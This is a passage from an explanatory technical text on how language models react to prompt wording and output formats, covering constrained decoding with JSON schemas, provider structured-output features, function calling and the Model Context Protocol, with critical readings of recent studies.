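Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers marked the answers. Rewording a prompt can change how a model expresses an answer without changing the answer itself, and rigid marking counts this as an error. For example, a program that looks for the letter "B" may reject "the second option", which means the same thing. Another common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, rather than checking what it would write.

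Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual methods where available, and again by using a language model to judge whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was about half a point.

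The judge also made the rankings of models more stable across templates. A rank correlation is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the rankings still varied between templates.

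On a set of mathematics problems, the usual marking was already as stable as the judge. The marking program simplifies expressions and tests whether they are equivalent, so it can accept both 1/2 and 0.5. This works because mathematical notation has exact rules for deciding when two answers are the same.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have little effect. On the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. For Gemma 2 on GPQA, that share was 48%. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences.

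Average accuracy can hide such changes. Suppose one template leads a model to answer the first of two questions correctly and the second incorrectly, and another template does the reverse. Both score 50%, although the choice of template decided every answer. Sadrieh calculated how much of the sensitivity disappears in this way. For each question, he compared the gap between its own best and worst templates (the local span) with the gap between the templates that were best and worst for the whole dataset (the global span):

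hidden share = 1 − global span / local span

The hidden share is 100% in the two-question example and averaged 54% in Sadrieh's experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. So Hua and colleagues make a good case that benchmark scores are more stable than people thought, but not that individual answers are.

### One character between the examples

Su and colleagues tried 30 characters as the separator between the worked examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. The table shows the accuracy with each one on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects.

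| Model | Worst separator | Best separator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (line break) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64.2% (closing parenthesis) | 80.2% (!) |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) |

These are extremes. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all the separators, so its result with the question mark was unusually bad. On ARC-Challenge, the best and worst results for each of the four open models differed by only 2 to 10 points.

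Su and colleagues used a standard automatic scoring program, so some of these gaps may be of the kind that Hua and colleagues describe. But another test suggests that the separator also affects how a model processes the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had to look up an entry in a small dictionary in the prompt, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Replacing a space with a line break increased the correct key's measured influence on the output by 25% relative to the other keys.

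Su and colleagues partly remedied the problem by adding a line to the prompt that named the separator. On a test of everyday knowledge, this raised the average accuracy of the larger Llama from 52.2% to 77.8%. The line defines a piece of notation, as the manual for a formal language would, but in ordinary English.

### When the answer is right but the format is wrong

Mehta's experiment distinguishes wrong answers from answers that a program can't read. He put 200 questions from each of seven tasks into five wrappers, templates that set the layout and the required form of the answer. Four models answered every wrapped question five times, which produced 140,000 responses. His Format Sensitivity Index is the difference between a model's accuracy with its best wrapper and with its worst. Averaged over the tasks, the index was 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2.4 points for the 72-billion-parameter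 Qwen2.5.

Phi-4 did worst when the wrapper asked for a JSON object without markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It began 85.3% of these responses with the markdown symbols that introduce a block of code. Mehta's program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the responses, and it counted the rest as wrong. Across all models, tasks and wrappers, when the share of answers the program could extract was 10 points higher, accuracy was about 8 points higher.

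Part of that relationship is automatic, because an unreadable answer could never count as correct. Mehta also limited responses to 24 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, even though one wrapper included an instruction to reason before answering. The results are therefore better evidence of whether these models produced the required format than of whether they could have answered correctly.

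Whether such a failure is an artifact depends on who or what uses the answer. A person who asks for the capital of Norway can ignore stray symbols around "Oslo". A booking program that accepts only JSON may reject the whole response, leaving the traveler without a ticket even though the model chose the right flight.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured the choice of answer and its format separately. Eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each had to label 4,000 short news items as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. They also had to copy a supporting phrase and three key terms from each item, and return everything as JSON. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote four versions of the instructions and ran each three times at a temperature of 0.2.

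When the prompt was reworded, seven of the models gave the same label as under the original prompt 83% to 96% of the time. The exception was Olmo 3, whose labels matched at most 35% of the time. The format was much less stable for some models. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained a valid JSON object.

| Model | Original prompt | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
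| Mistral | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3 | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Olmo 3 | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 |

Chance can't explain the collapse for Qwen2.5, because it produced valid JSON in all three runs of the original prompt for 98.4% of the news items. The models also tended to ignore the instruction to write only the JSON object, and none obeyed it more than about 15% of the time under any wording.

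### When a rewording changes the meaning

The prompts in Maiti and Chowdhury's appendix differ in a way that may matter, although they describe the rewordings as identical in meaning. The original prompt and the second rewording require the three key terms to be "a list", while the first and third rewordings ask only for three distinct substrings. Qwen2.5 failed on exactly the two versions without "list". In the failed response they print, the model wrote the three terms one after another but left out the square brackets that make them a list in JSON.

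This shows how easily a paraphrase can lose a detail that a program needs. But it doesn't justify the model's output, which was not valid JSON on any reading of the instructions, or explain why Llama 3 failed on the second rewording and succeeded on the third.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and shortness of breath. A model identified chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original description, but switched to pulmonary edema when the sentences were restructured. Such a change could harm a patient, but one example doesn't show how often it happens, and the models Alkaeed chose are old. Some of the word substitutions in the paper are also doubtful. One replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for this.

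In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) set out to test more than paraphrases. They made ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, some with typing errors, vague qualifiers or irrelevant background, and gave them to Alibaba's Qwen-plus. Another model scored the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had more consistent ones, which Xie and colleagues call a scaling law. In their fitted line, a standard deviation of 5 points goes with an average score of about 88, and one of 20 points with about 72. The 100-point maximum would produce some of this pattern anyway, because scores that average 99 have almost no room to vary.

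They also found that instructions with technical terms and explicit directions tended to be more stable. So they built a program that rewrites vague requests, for instance by turning "Check the inputs" into "Validate function parameters". The rewrites reduced the variance of scores on programming tasks by 40.7%. But as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, "Check the inputs" could mean checking the data's type or checking whether the values make sense. A rewrite that picks one meaning will make responses more consistent even if the user meant the other.

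### Why models react to wording

We would expect a system trained to predict text to have some sensitivity to wording. On the web, a question in legal prose tends to get a different sort of answer from one full of slang, even if both mean the same thing. The model learns these correlations between style and content, and instruction tuning may not fully undo them. This explanation fits poorly with some of the results on separators, because exclamation marks worked very well even though they rarely separate examples in ordinary text.

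Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A language model processes a prompt in stages called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Let h₀ and h₁ be these lists at some layer for two prompts with the same meaning, and let y be the correct next token. The gradient g describes how quickly the logarithm of y's probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

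log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. By a standard inequality, the size of this sum is never greater than the length of g times the length of h₁ − h₀:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the model moved paraphrases close together, the right-hand side would be small and the probabilities would have to be similar. But Liu and Chu found that the distance between paraphrases grew from nearly 0 to about 70 over the layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers.

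A large upper limit allows a large difference in probability but doesn't show that there is one. For example, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. If h₁ − h₀ is (3, 4), with length 5, the logarithm changes by 2.5, the most the limit allows, and the correct token becomes about 12 times as likely. If h₁ − h₀ is (4, −3), its length and the limit are the same, but the logarithm doesn't change at all. The approximation is also least reliable when h₀ and h₁ are far apart, which is where Liu and Chu need it.

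The comparison with the image classifier has another weakness. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's lists to length 1 before measuring distances, but the language model's distance of 70 is impossible between lists of that length. Some of the growth in the language model may therefore come from longer lists rather than greater separation. Their best evidence is that the model became less sensitive to the wording when they removed the difference between the two prompts at one layer. They tested only language models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

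### Training models to react less

Sadrieh found that training a model on many phrasings of each task usually improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between phrasings on individual examples. Training computes a small change to every parameter from each phrasing, and these changes can conflict. For 57% of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes from at least two phrasings were in opposite directions.

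Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest of the parameter changes that the different phrasings produce, finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the changes in that direction. If three phrasings would change a parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, ordinary averaging gives +0.1, while Prompt-TIES drops the −0.3 and gives +0.3. This roughly halved the variation between phrasings on the two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, but the advantage disappeared on two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh had trained those larger models by adding a small set of new parameters, which uses fewer computing resources, and he suspects that this method, rather than the models' size, was the reason.

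Consistent answers were not always correct. Sadrieh inspected six questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially erratic. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions about the same fact. GLM4, a model with 9 billion parameters, correctly answered 76.7% of the questions in at least one form but only 12.1% in all four. After training on all four forms, these figures rose to 92.2% and 19.6%. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left the second figure at 12.1%, so the variety of forms mattered more than the amount of training.

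The low figures partly reflect how much the forms differ in difficulty. Guessing gets half of all true-or-false questions right but almost no open ones, and people recognize more answers than they can recall. GLM4 originally filled in the blank correctly for only 24.8% of the items, so it could not have answered more than that correctly in all four forms.

### Larger models and human respondents

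The evidence about stronger models is limited and mixed. The wrapper hardly affected the largest Qwen in Mehta's experiment, and Liu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter GLM4 was more consistent without special training than the smaller one was with it. But the large Llama in Su and colleagues' experiment was about as sensitive to the separator as the small one, and GPT-4o had the widest gap of all. The closed models in these studies, such as GPT-4o (from 2024), GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far behind the best models of 2026. Current models are probably less sensitive on easy questions, but these experiments can't show by how much.

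Wording affects people too, so it would be unfair to expect it to have no effect on models. In an American survey experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of one group said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of another group said it should forbid them. A logician would probably formalize both questions the same way, since forbidding something means not allowing it.

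The respondents were reacting to a difference in tone, however, because "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". A person's score on a multiple-choice exam would hardly drop from 79% to 33% because a different character was printed between the sample questions. A competent human travel agent would book the same flight for both versions of the Oslo request.

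## JSON schemas and constrained decoding

When a reworded prompt no longer mentioned a list, Qwen2.5 left out the square brackets that JSON requires. Constrained decoding prevents such errors by blocking every token that would break the required format. Shin and colleagues used a form of it to keep GPT-3's output within their restricted English. Developers now use it mostly to get JSON that fits a schema.

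JSON Schema is a standard notation for describing which fields a JSON object must have and what each field may contain. A schema for part of the Oslo request could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "airport": {"enum": ["Gardermoen", "Oslo Torp"]},
    "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "arrive_before_hour": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["airport", "date", "arrive_before_hour"],
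  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword "enum" introduces a list of the only permitted values. The last two lines require all three fields and forbid any others. This object fits the schema:

```
{"airport": "Gardermoen", "date": "2026-10-20", "arrive_before_hour": 12}
```

An object with "noon" in place of 12, or "next Tuesday" as the date, would not fit.

### Blocking tokens

The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted output. In simplified form, with a vertical bar for "or", the grammar for this schema is

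```
OBJECT  → {"airport": AIRPORT, "date": DATE, "arrive_before_hour": INTEGER}
AIRPORT → "Gardermoen" | "Oslo Torp"
DATE    → "YYYY-MM-DD", with digits for the letters
```

Before each new token, a parser compares the output so far with the grammar and returns the tokens that may come next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. The software then masks all other tokens by setting their probability to zero, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token in the usual way.

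Let x be the prompt, o₍<t₎ the output before position t, and V the set of tokens that the grammar allows there. The masked distribution q is

q(oₜ | x, o₍<t₎) = p(oₜ | x, o₍<t₎) / Zₜ if oₜ is in V, and 0 otherwise

where Zₜ is the total probability that the model gave to the tokens in V. Suppose the model has just written the name of the last field. It gives 50% to "12", 20% to "11" and 30% to a quotation mark, with which it would begin the word "noon". The grammar allows only an integer, so Zₜ is 0.7. The probability of "12" rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, and that of "11" to about 29%.

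A model may have more than a hundred thousand tokens in its vocabulary, so checking them all at every step could be slow. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a method that does much of this checking in advance and generates JSON and program code almost as fast as a model without constraints. Tokens also don't line up neatly with a grammar's symbols. One token may contain a quotation mark, a comma and a space, and crude software may force the model to write them separately, which it would rarely do on its own. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such misalignment can make answers significantly less accurate.

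### How masking can change the answer

Masking checks only the next token, which can distort the result. Suppose the model is filling in the airport field and each word is one token. The model starts with "Oslo" 90% of the time and "Gardermoen" 10% of the time. After "Oslo", it continues with "Gardermoen" 90% of the time and "Torp" 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the schema above does allow "Gardermoen" and "Oslo Torp" while forbidding "Oslo Gardermoen".

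| Content of the field | No constraint | Masking each token | Free outputs, with invalid ones discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oslo Gardermoen" | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| "Oslo Torp" | 9% | 90% | 47% |
| "Gardermoen" | 10% | 10% | 53% |

The mask allows "Oslo" because a permitted value begins with it. The only permitted continuation is then "Torp", so the model outputs the distant airport 90% of the time, compared with 9% without the mask.

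The last column shows what the model would produce if the software let it write freely and threw away every invalid output. This gives the model's own distribution, conditional on the output being valid. To get the same result token by token, the software has to weight each token by the probability that a free continuation from there would end up valid. This probability is 0.1 after "Oslo" and 1 after "Gardermoen", so the probability of starting with "Oslo" should be

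(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 47%

Park and colleagues proposed this correction in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the paper's algorithm, ASAp, estimates them by generating many outputs and learning which beginnings lead to dead ends. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before its estimates start to converge, which is too slow for a booking assistant.

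*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) offers a compromise between ordinary masking and ASAp. When a forbidden token comes up, ordinary masking backs up by just that token, while ASAp goes back to the beginning. The 2024 method backs up a variable distance, usually to a recent point where several next tokens were plausible. It is faster than ASAp but only approximates the correct distribution.

Even the correct distribution may not be what the traveler needs. Counting both forms of the name, the model named Gardermoen in 91% of its unconstrained outputs but in only 53% of the valid ones. A simpler remedy is to add "Oslo Gardermoen" to the list of permitted values, or to put the list in the prompt so that the model is less likely to start a name it can't finish. Masking changes almost nothing when the model already gives nearly all its probability to valid outputs.

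### Whether constraints harm reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. They compared free text with several ways of getting JSON, including simply asking for it and using JSON mode, a provider's setting that ensures valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in percent, averaged over differently worded prompts.

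| Task | Free text | JSON on request | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

On the arithmetic problems, asking for JSON without enforcing a schema lowered scores by about seven points, and enforcing one recovered more than half of the loss. This is hard to explain if masking causes the loss. But most of these averages varied by several points between prompts, so the smaller differences mean little.

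Some of the worst results have ordinary explanations. In the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before it reasoned. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified a schema as well as asking for JSON, but about 60% of its JSON responses to these problems did not parse, which probably accounts for much of the drop. JSON mode helped on some classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing among 49 diseases, perhaps because the format kept it from giving answers that weren't on the list.

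The evidence of harm is stronger for very small models, which people run on phones and laptops. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave 1,000 problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5% of the outputs fit the schema and 19.7% of the answers were correct. When software enforced a schema with a single answer field, all the outputs fit the schema, but only 11.0% of the answers were correct.

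The loss would be smaller in practice than these figures suggest, because the 19.7% includes correct answers inside malformed JSON. If we count only correct answers that a program could use, the rate is 12.0% with the prompt alone and 11.0% with the schema. The rise in wrong outputs that fit the schema, from 49.5% to 88.9%, is more worrying, because a program that checks only the format would accept all of them.

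In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had to schedule 200 meetings. It filled in the calendar entry correctly 91.5% of the time when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 48.0% when software enforced the schema. Malformed JSON doesn't explain the difference, because every output fit the schema in both cases. Nearly all the additional errors under enforcement were wrong durations. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

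Ray doesn't explain why durations went wrong. The prompts may also have differed between the two versions. The template in his appendix doesn't list the field names, and without enforcement a model could hardly have guessed them all correctly 200 times. So the prompt used without enforcement probably contained more information than this template, and it is unclear whether the prompt used with enforcement contained the same information.

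Differences of that kind are what Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, blame for most of the reported harm. (This is a different team from the Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan who trained models on AMR graphs.) They prove that masking can't make the correct answer less likely under certain conditions. Let R be the reasoning that the model has already written and Y* the correct answer, which is T tokens long. By the masking formula, the probability of Y* becomes

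q(Y* | x, R) = p(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability. If the mask removes any token the model might have picked along the way, the probability rises.

The proof assumes that the prompt, the required output format and the reasoning are the same with and without masking, and that the constraint allows the correct answer. It also counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect. In the airport example, the only correct answer is therefore "Gardermoen", which has a probability of 10% with or without the mask, as the proof requires. But without the mask, a program would reject the 81% of outputs that read "Oslo Gardermoen", and someone would notice. With the mask, those outputs become bookings to Torp. The proof is correct, but it counts a rejected output and a booking to the wrong airport as the same kind of failure.

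It also doesn't settle what happens when the model writes its reasoning inside the JSON object, because the mask can change that reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect could be positive or negative in that case.

The study tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using the largest only to extract answers from other models' reasoning. The clearest comparisons come from models that already produced the right format without enforcement. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters had to join the last letters of eight names, and it scored 34.4% in JSON whether or not software enforced the format. The comparison is uninformative for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 because none of its responses were in the required JSON format without enforcement, so its score in that condition was zero and could not have fallen.

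Reasoning inside JSON did hurt some models badly. On the version with four names, the same Llama scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text and then wrote the answer as JSON. Software enforced the JSON format in both cases. The gap was much smaller for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which scored 93.3% when it reasoned inside JSON and 95.7% when it reasoned in ordinary text first.

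Constraints can also improve answers if they include knowledge about the task. For example, if the task is to join the last letters of four names, the answer must have exactly four letters. Nguyen and colleagues call such a rule a validity constraint. Enforcing it raised Llama 3's score from 53.6% to 71.0%, the largest gain from a constraint of this type. Enforcing the JSON format alone had added nothing. In one response, the model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but gave its answer as "oya". The constraint made it supply the missing letter. Some other gains came from removing spaces between letters, which simpler software could have done afterwards.

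In another of their tests, the constraint conflicted with the prompt. The prompt called for film reviews to be labeled "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". The accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 92.6% to 83.4%, which means it made more than twice as many errors. Nguyen and colleagues still find it encouraging that the model did so well without the usual labels.

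All three papers support letting a model reason freely and constraining only its final answer. When Ray tried this with four small models, they answered 40.7% of the problems correctly in valid JSON, compared with 26.8% when the schema had only an answer field. None of the papers tested the strongest current models, and Nguyen and colleagues turned off thinking mode in the models that had it. Masking probably does little harm to a large model that can already produce the required format and reasons before it answers.

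### What the main providers offer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let developers supply a JSON schema for a model's response. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, reported that a new GPT-4o model matched complex schemas 100% of the time in the company's own tests, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better, so the improvement did not come from constrained decoding alone.

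Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the steps above. Anthropic compiles the schema into a grammar, keeps it for 24 hours after its last use, and uses it to constrain the model's sampling. Anthropic also adds a prompt that explains the expected format, which should reduce mismatches like the one with the film reviews.

Each company supports only part of JSON Schema, according to the Anthropic page, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs*.

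| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum and maximum for numbers** | Not supported | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Supported |
| **Optional fields** | Up to 24 per request | Only by permitting an empty value, null | Supported |
| **Fields not listed in the schema** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Developer decides |

As a workaround for limits on numbers, Anthropic's developer tools move a rule such as "at least 100" into the field's description, where the model can read it. The model may still break the rule, but many of the tools check the finished response against the original rule, so the developer's program can detect the violation.

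Field order matters because a model that writes its answer first can't use reasoning that comes after it. OpenAI's models follow the order in the schema, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced the same for Gemini 2.5 and later. Anthropic's models put required fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer. Anthropic advises developers to keep step-by-step reasoning out of the schema because asking for it there may lead the model to refuse. OpenAI's guide, by contrast, includes a mathematics example with a field for each step of the explanation.

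Despite the guarantees, a response may not match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit in the middle of an object. Anthropic also warns that a model may change the capitalization of a permitted value, so a program that accepts only "Oslo Torp" could receive "Oslo torp".

### What the guarantee covers

Apart from these exceptions, constrained decoding guarantees that the output matches the schema, but not that the content is what the user meant. OpenAI warns that structured outputs can still contain mistakes, and Google tells developers to prepare for outputs that are "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect".

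A strict schema can lead a model to invent content. If the traveler types "Thanks, that's all", the schema for the Oslo request still requires an airport, a date and an hour. OpenAI warns that a model may make up values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty values instead. That works only if the schema permits empty values, and the Oslo schema doesn't.

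When the traveler does want a flight, on October 20, the model might produce this:

```
{"airport": "Oslo Torp", "date": "2026-10-21", "arrive_before_hour": 12}
```

The object fits the schema, but the date is a day late and the airport is the distant one. A tighter schema could exclude Torp or past dates, but not October 21, because other travelers will want to fly that day and the developer wrote the schema before this traveler made the request.

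## Function calling

A wrong date in a JSON object does no harm until a program acts on it, which happens in function calling when the program runs the function the model named.

### One exchange

A developer first defines the functions that the model may use. A definition for the flight search in Yao and colleagues' simulated airline could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "search_direct_flight",
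  "description": "Find direct flights between two airports on a date.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin": {"type": "string", "description": "Departure airport code"},
      "destination": {"type": "string", "description": "Arrival airport code"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date"]
  }
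}
```

The software puts this definition into the prompt together with the traveler's request for the cheapest flight to Oslo that arrives before noon. Suppose the traveler has also mentioned Heathrow and October 20. Instead of a reply, the model writes a call:

```
{"name": "search_direct_flight",
 "arguments": {"origin": "LHR", "destination": "OSL", "date": "2026-10-20"}}
```

The model can't run the function itself. The program around it reads the call, checks it against the schema and queries the airline's system. It then adds the result to the prompt as more text:

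```
[{"flight": "XY101", "arrives": "10:55", "price": 142},
 {"flight": "XY205", "arrives": "11:40", "price": 118},
 {"flight": "XY309", "arrives": "14:20", "price": 89}]
```

The model continues from this longer prompt. It should pick XY205, the cheaper of the two flights that land before noon, and write another call, this time to a booking function. When it has no more functions to call, it writes a reply to the traveler.

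The schema requires three pieces of text, one of them formatted as a date, and a program can check that. But a function that cancels a flight could take the same three arguments. Only the name and the description distinguish the search from the cancellation, and both are in English. The schema also accepts "banana" as an airport, because the requirement to use an airport code appears only in a description.

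The model connects "find me a flight" to `search_direct_flight` by processing the function's definition like any other text in the prompt, whereas LUNAR used hand-written rules to make such connections.

### The Model Context Protocol

The common standard for such exchanges is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In MCP, functions are called tools, and a program that offers them is a server. An application sends the server a `tools/list` message to get the tools' definitions and a `tools/call` message to run a tool. An airline that sets up a server can offer its flight search to any assistant that supports the protocol.

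Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the software kits for building with MCP are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. Downloads don't measure how many people use the protocol, but no rival standard appears to be close to it in use.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from July 28, 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives March 30, 2027, as the target for the next. MCP standardizes the messages but not the choice of function. The specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can decide by itself when to call one.

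One change in the July version may give the model slightly more to do. Earlier versions could keep track of a session between an application and a server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to keep information between calls now issues an identifier, which comes back as an ordinary argument. If the identifier stands for a half-finished booking, the model may have to copy it correctly into the next call. A draft extension for uploading files gives the model less to do, because it marks an argument as a file and the application fills it in.

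### Reworded requests and similar functions

If a model chooses a function by reading, changing the text could lead it to choose a different one. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested this with 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test. In one version, they had a Llama model reword each request without changing its meaning, and a check of 50 rewordings found no change in meaning. In another, they kept the original requests but added functions for related tasks, raising the average number available from 2.7 to 5.6. The table gives the percentage of correct calls for five of the nine models.

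| Model | Original | Reworded request | Added functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Granite 3.1, 8 billion | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 88.5 |

The drop for reworded requests is partly due to the test marking correct answers wrong. One request is for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the test accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The reworded request has "Miami,FL", so models write "Miami, FL", which the test marks as wrong even though it accepts "FL", the state without the city.

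Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of the errors on reworded requests were mismatched argument values, and they attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the scoring. Llama 3.1 made errors on 17.5% of the reworded requests. If 70% to 90% of those errors were as harmless as "Miami, FL", the real error rate would be about 2% to 5%, close to the 3.5% on the original wording. But the paper doesn't report how many of the mismatches were harmless, so the real effect of rewording could be larger.

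A real weather service might also reject "Miami, FL". The type "string" allows any text. The developer knows which values the service accepts but hasn't put them in the schema. Listing them there would let the model choose a valid one.

The added functions caused smaller drops, but scoring is less likely to explain them. The errors were wrong functions, wrong arguments and extra calls. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one model called a function that returns the whole league table instead of one that looks up a single club. That call was not the best one, but the model could still have found the club in the table.

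### Misleading names and failed calls

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied 22 kinds of changes to 199 requests and tested 21 models, most of them open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Extra functions with the same name as the right one, or a similar purpose, generally lowered it by 10 to 20 points, and misleading names and information about the functions lowered it by about 40.

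In the misleading cases, the definitions included each function's price or response time, and the wrong function often had a name ending in "Budget" or "Fast". The models tended to choose it even when its description listed a higher cost, so they were evidently relying on the name. Only one function counts as correct for each request, so how much such an error would matter to a user depends on how much worse the chosen function is.

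The largest drops in this group came when Zhou and colleagues also abbreviated the correct function's name. A programmer can rename a function throughout a program without changing what the program does, but renaming it can change which function a model chooses, because the model uses the name as part of the evidence about what the function does.

Larger models were not reliably better at handling the misleading information. It lowered the score of LoopTool, a model trained to use tools, by 43 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and 51 points in the 32-billion-parameter version.

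Zhou and colleagues also made the first call fail, for instance by returning a message that the function had timed out. This lowered scores by about 30 points on average, even though the models could try again. One 3-billion-parameter model failed 808 of these tests. In 47% of the failures, it only wrote text instead of making a second call, often advising the user to try again later. In nearly all the rest, it called the wrong function or passed the wrong arguments.

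### Repeating a request

A model may make different calls from one run to the next, even when nothing has changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs in all.

He compared the runs in pairs. Tool sequence similarity depends on how many functions one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run's sequence into the other's:

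similarity = 1 − number of changes / length of the longer sequence

If one run searches and books, and another searches, looks up the customer and books, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Argument consistency is the number of arguments that two calls share, divided by the number of distinct arguments across both. Two flight searches with three arguments each that differ only in the date share two of four distinct arguments, so they score 0.5.

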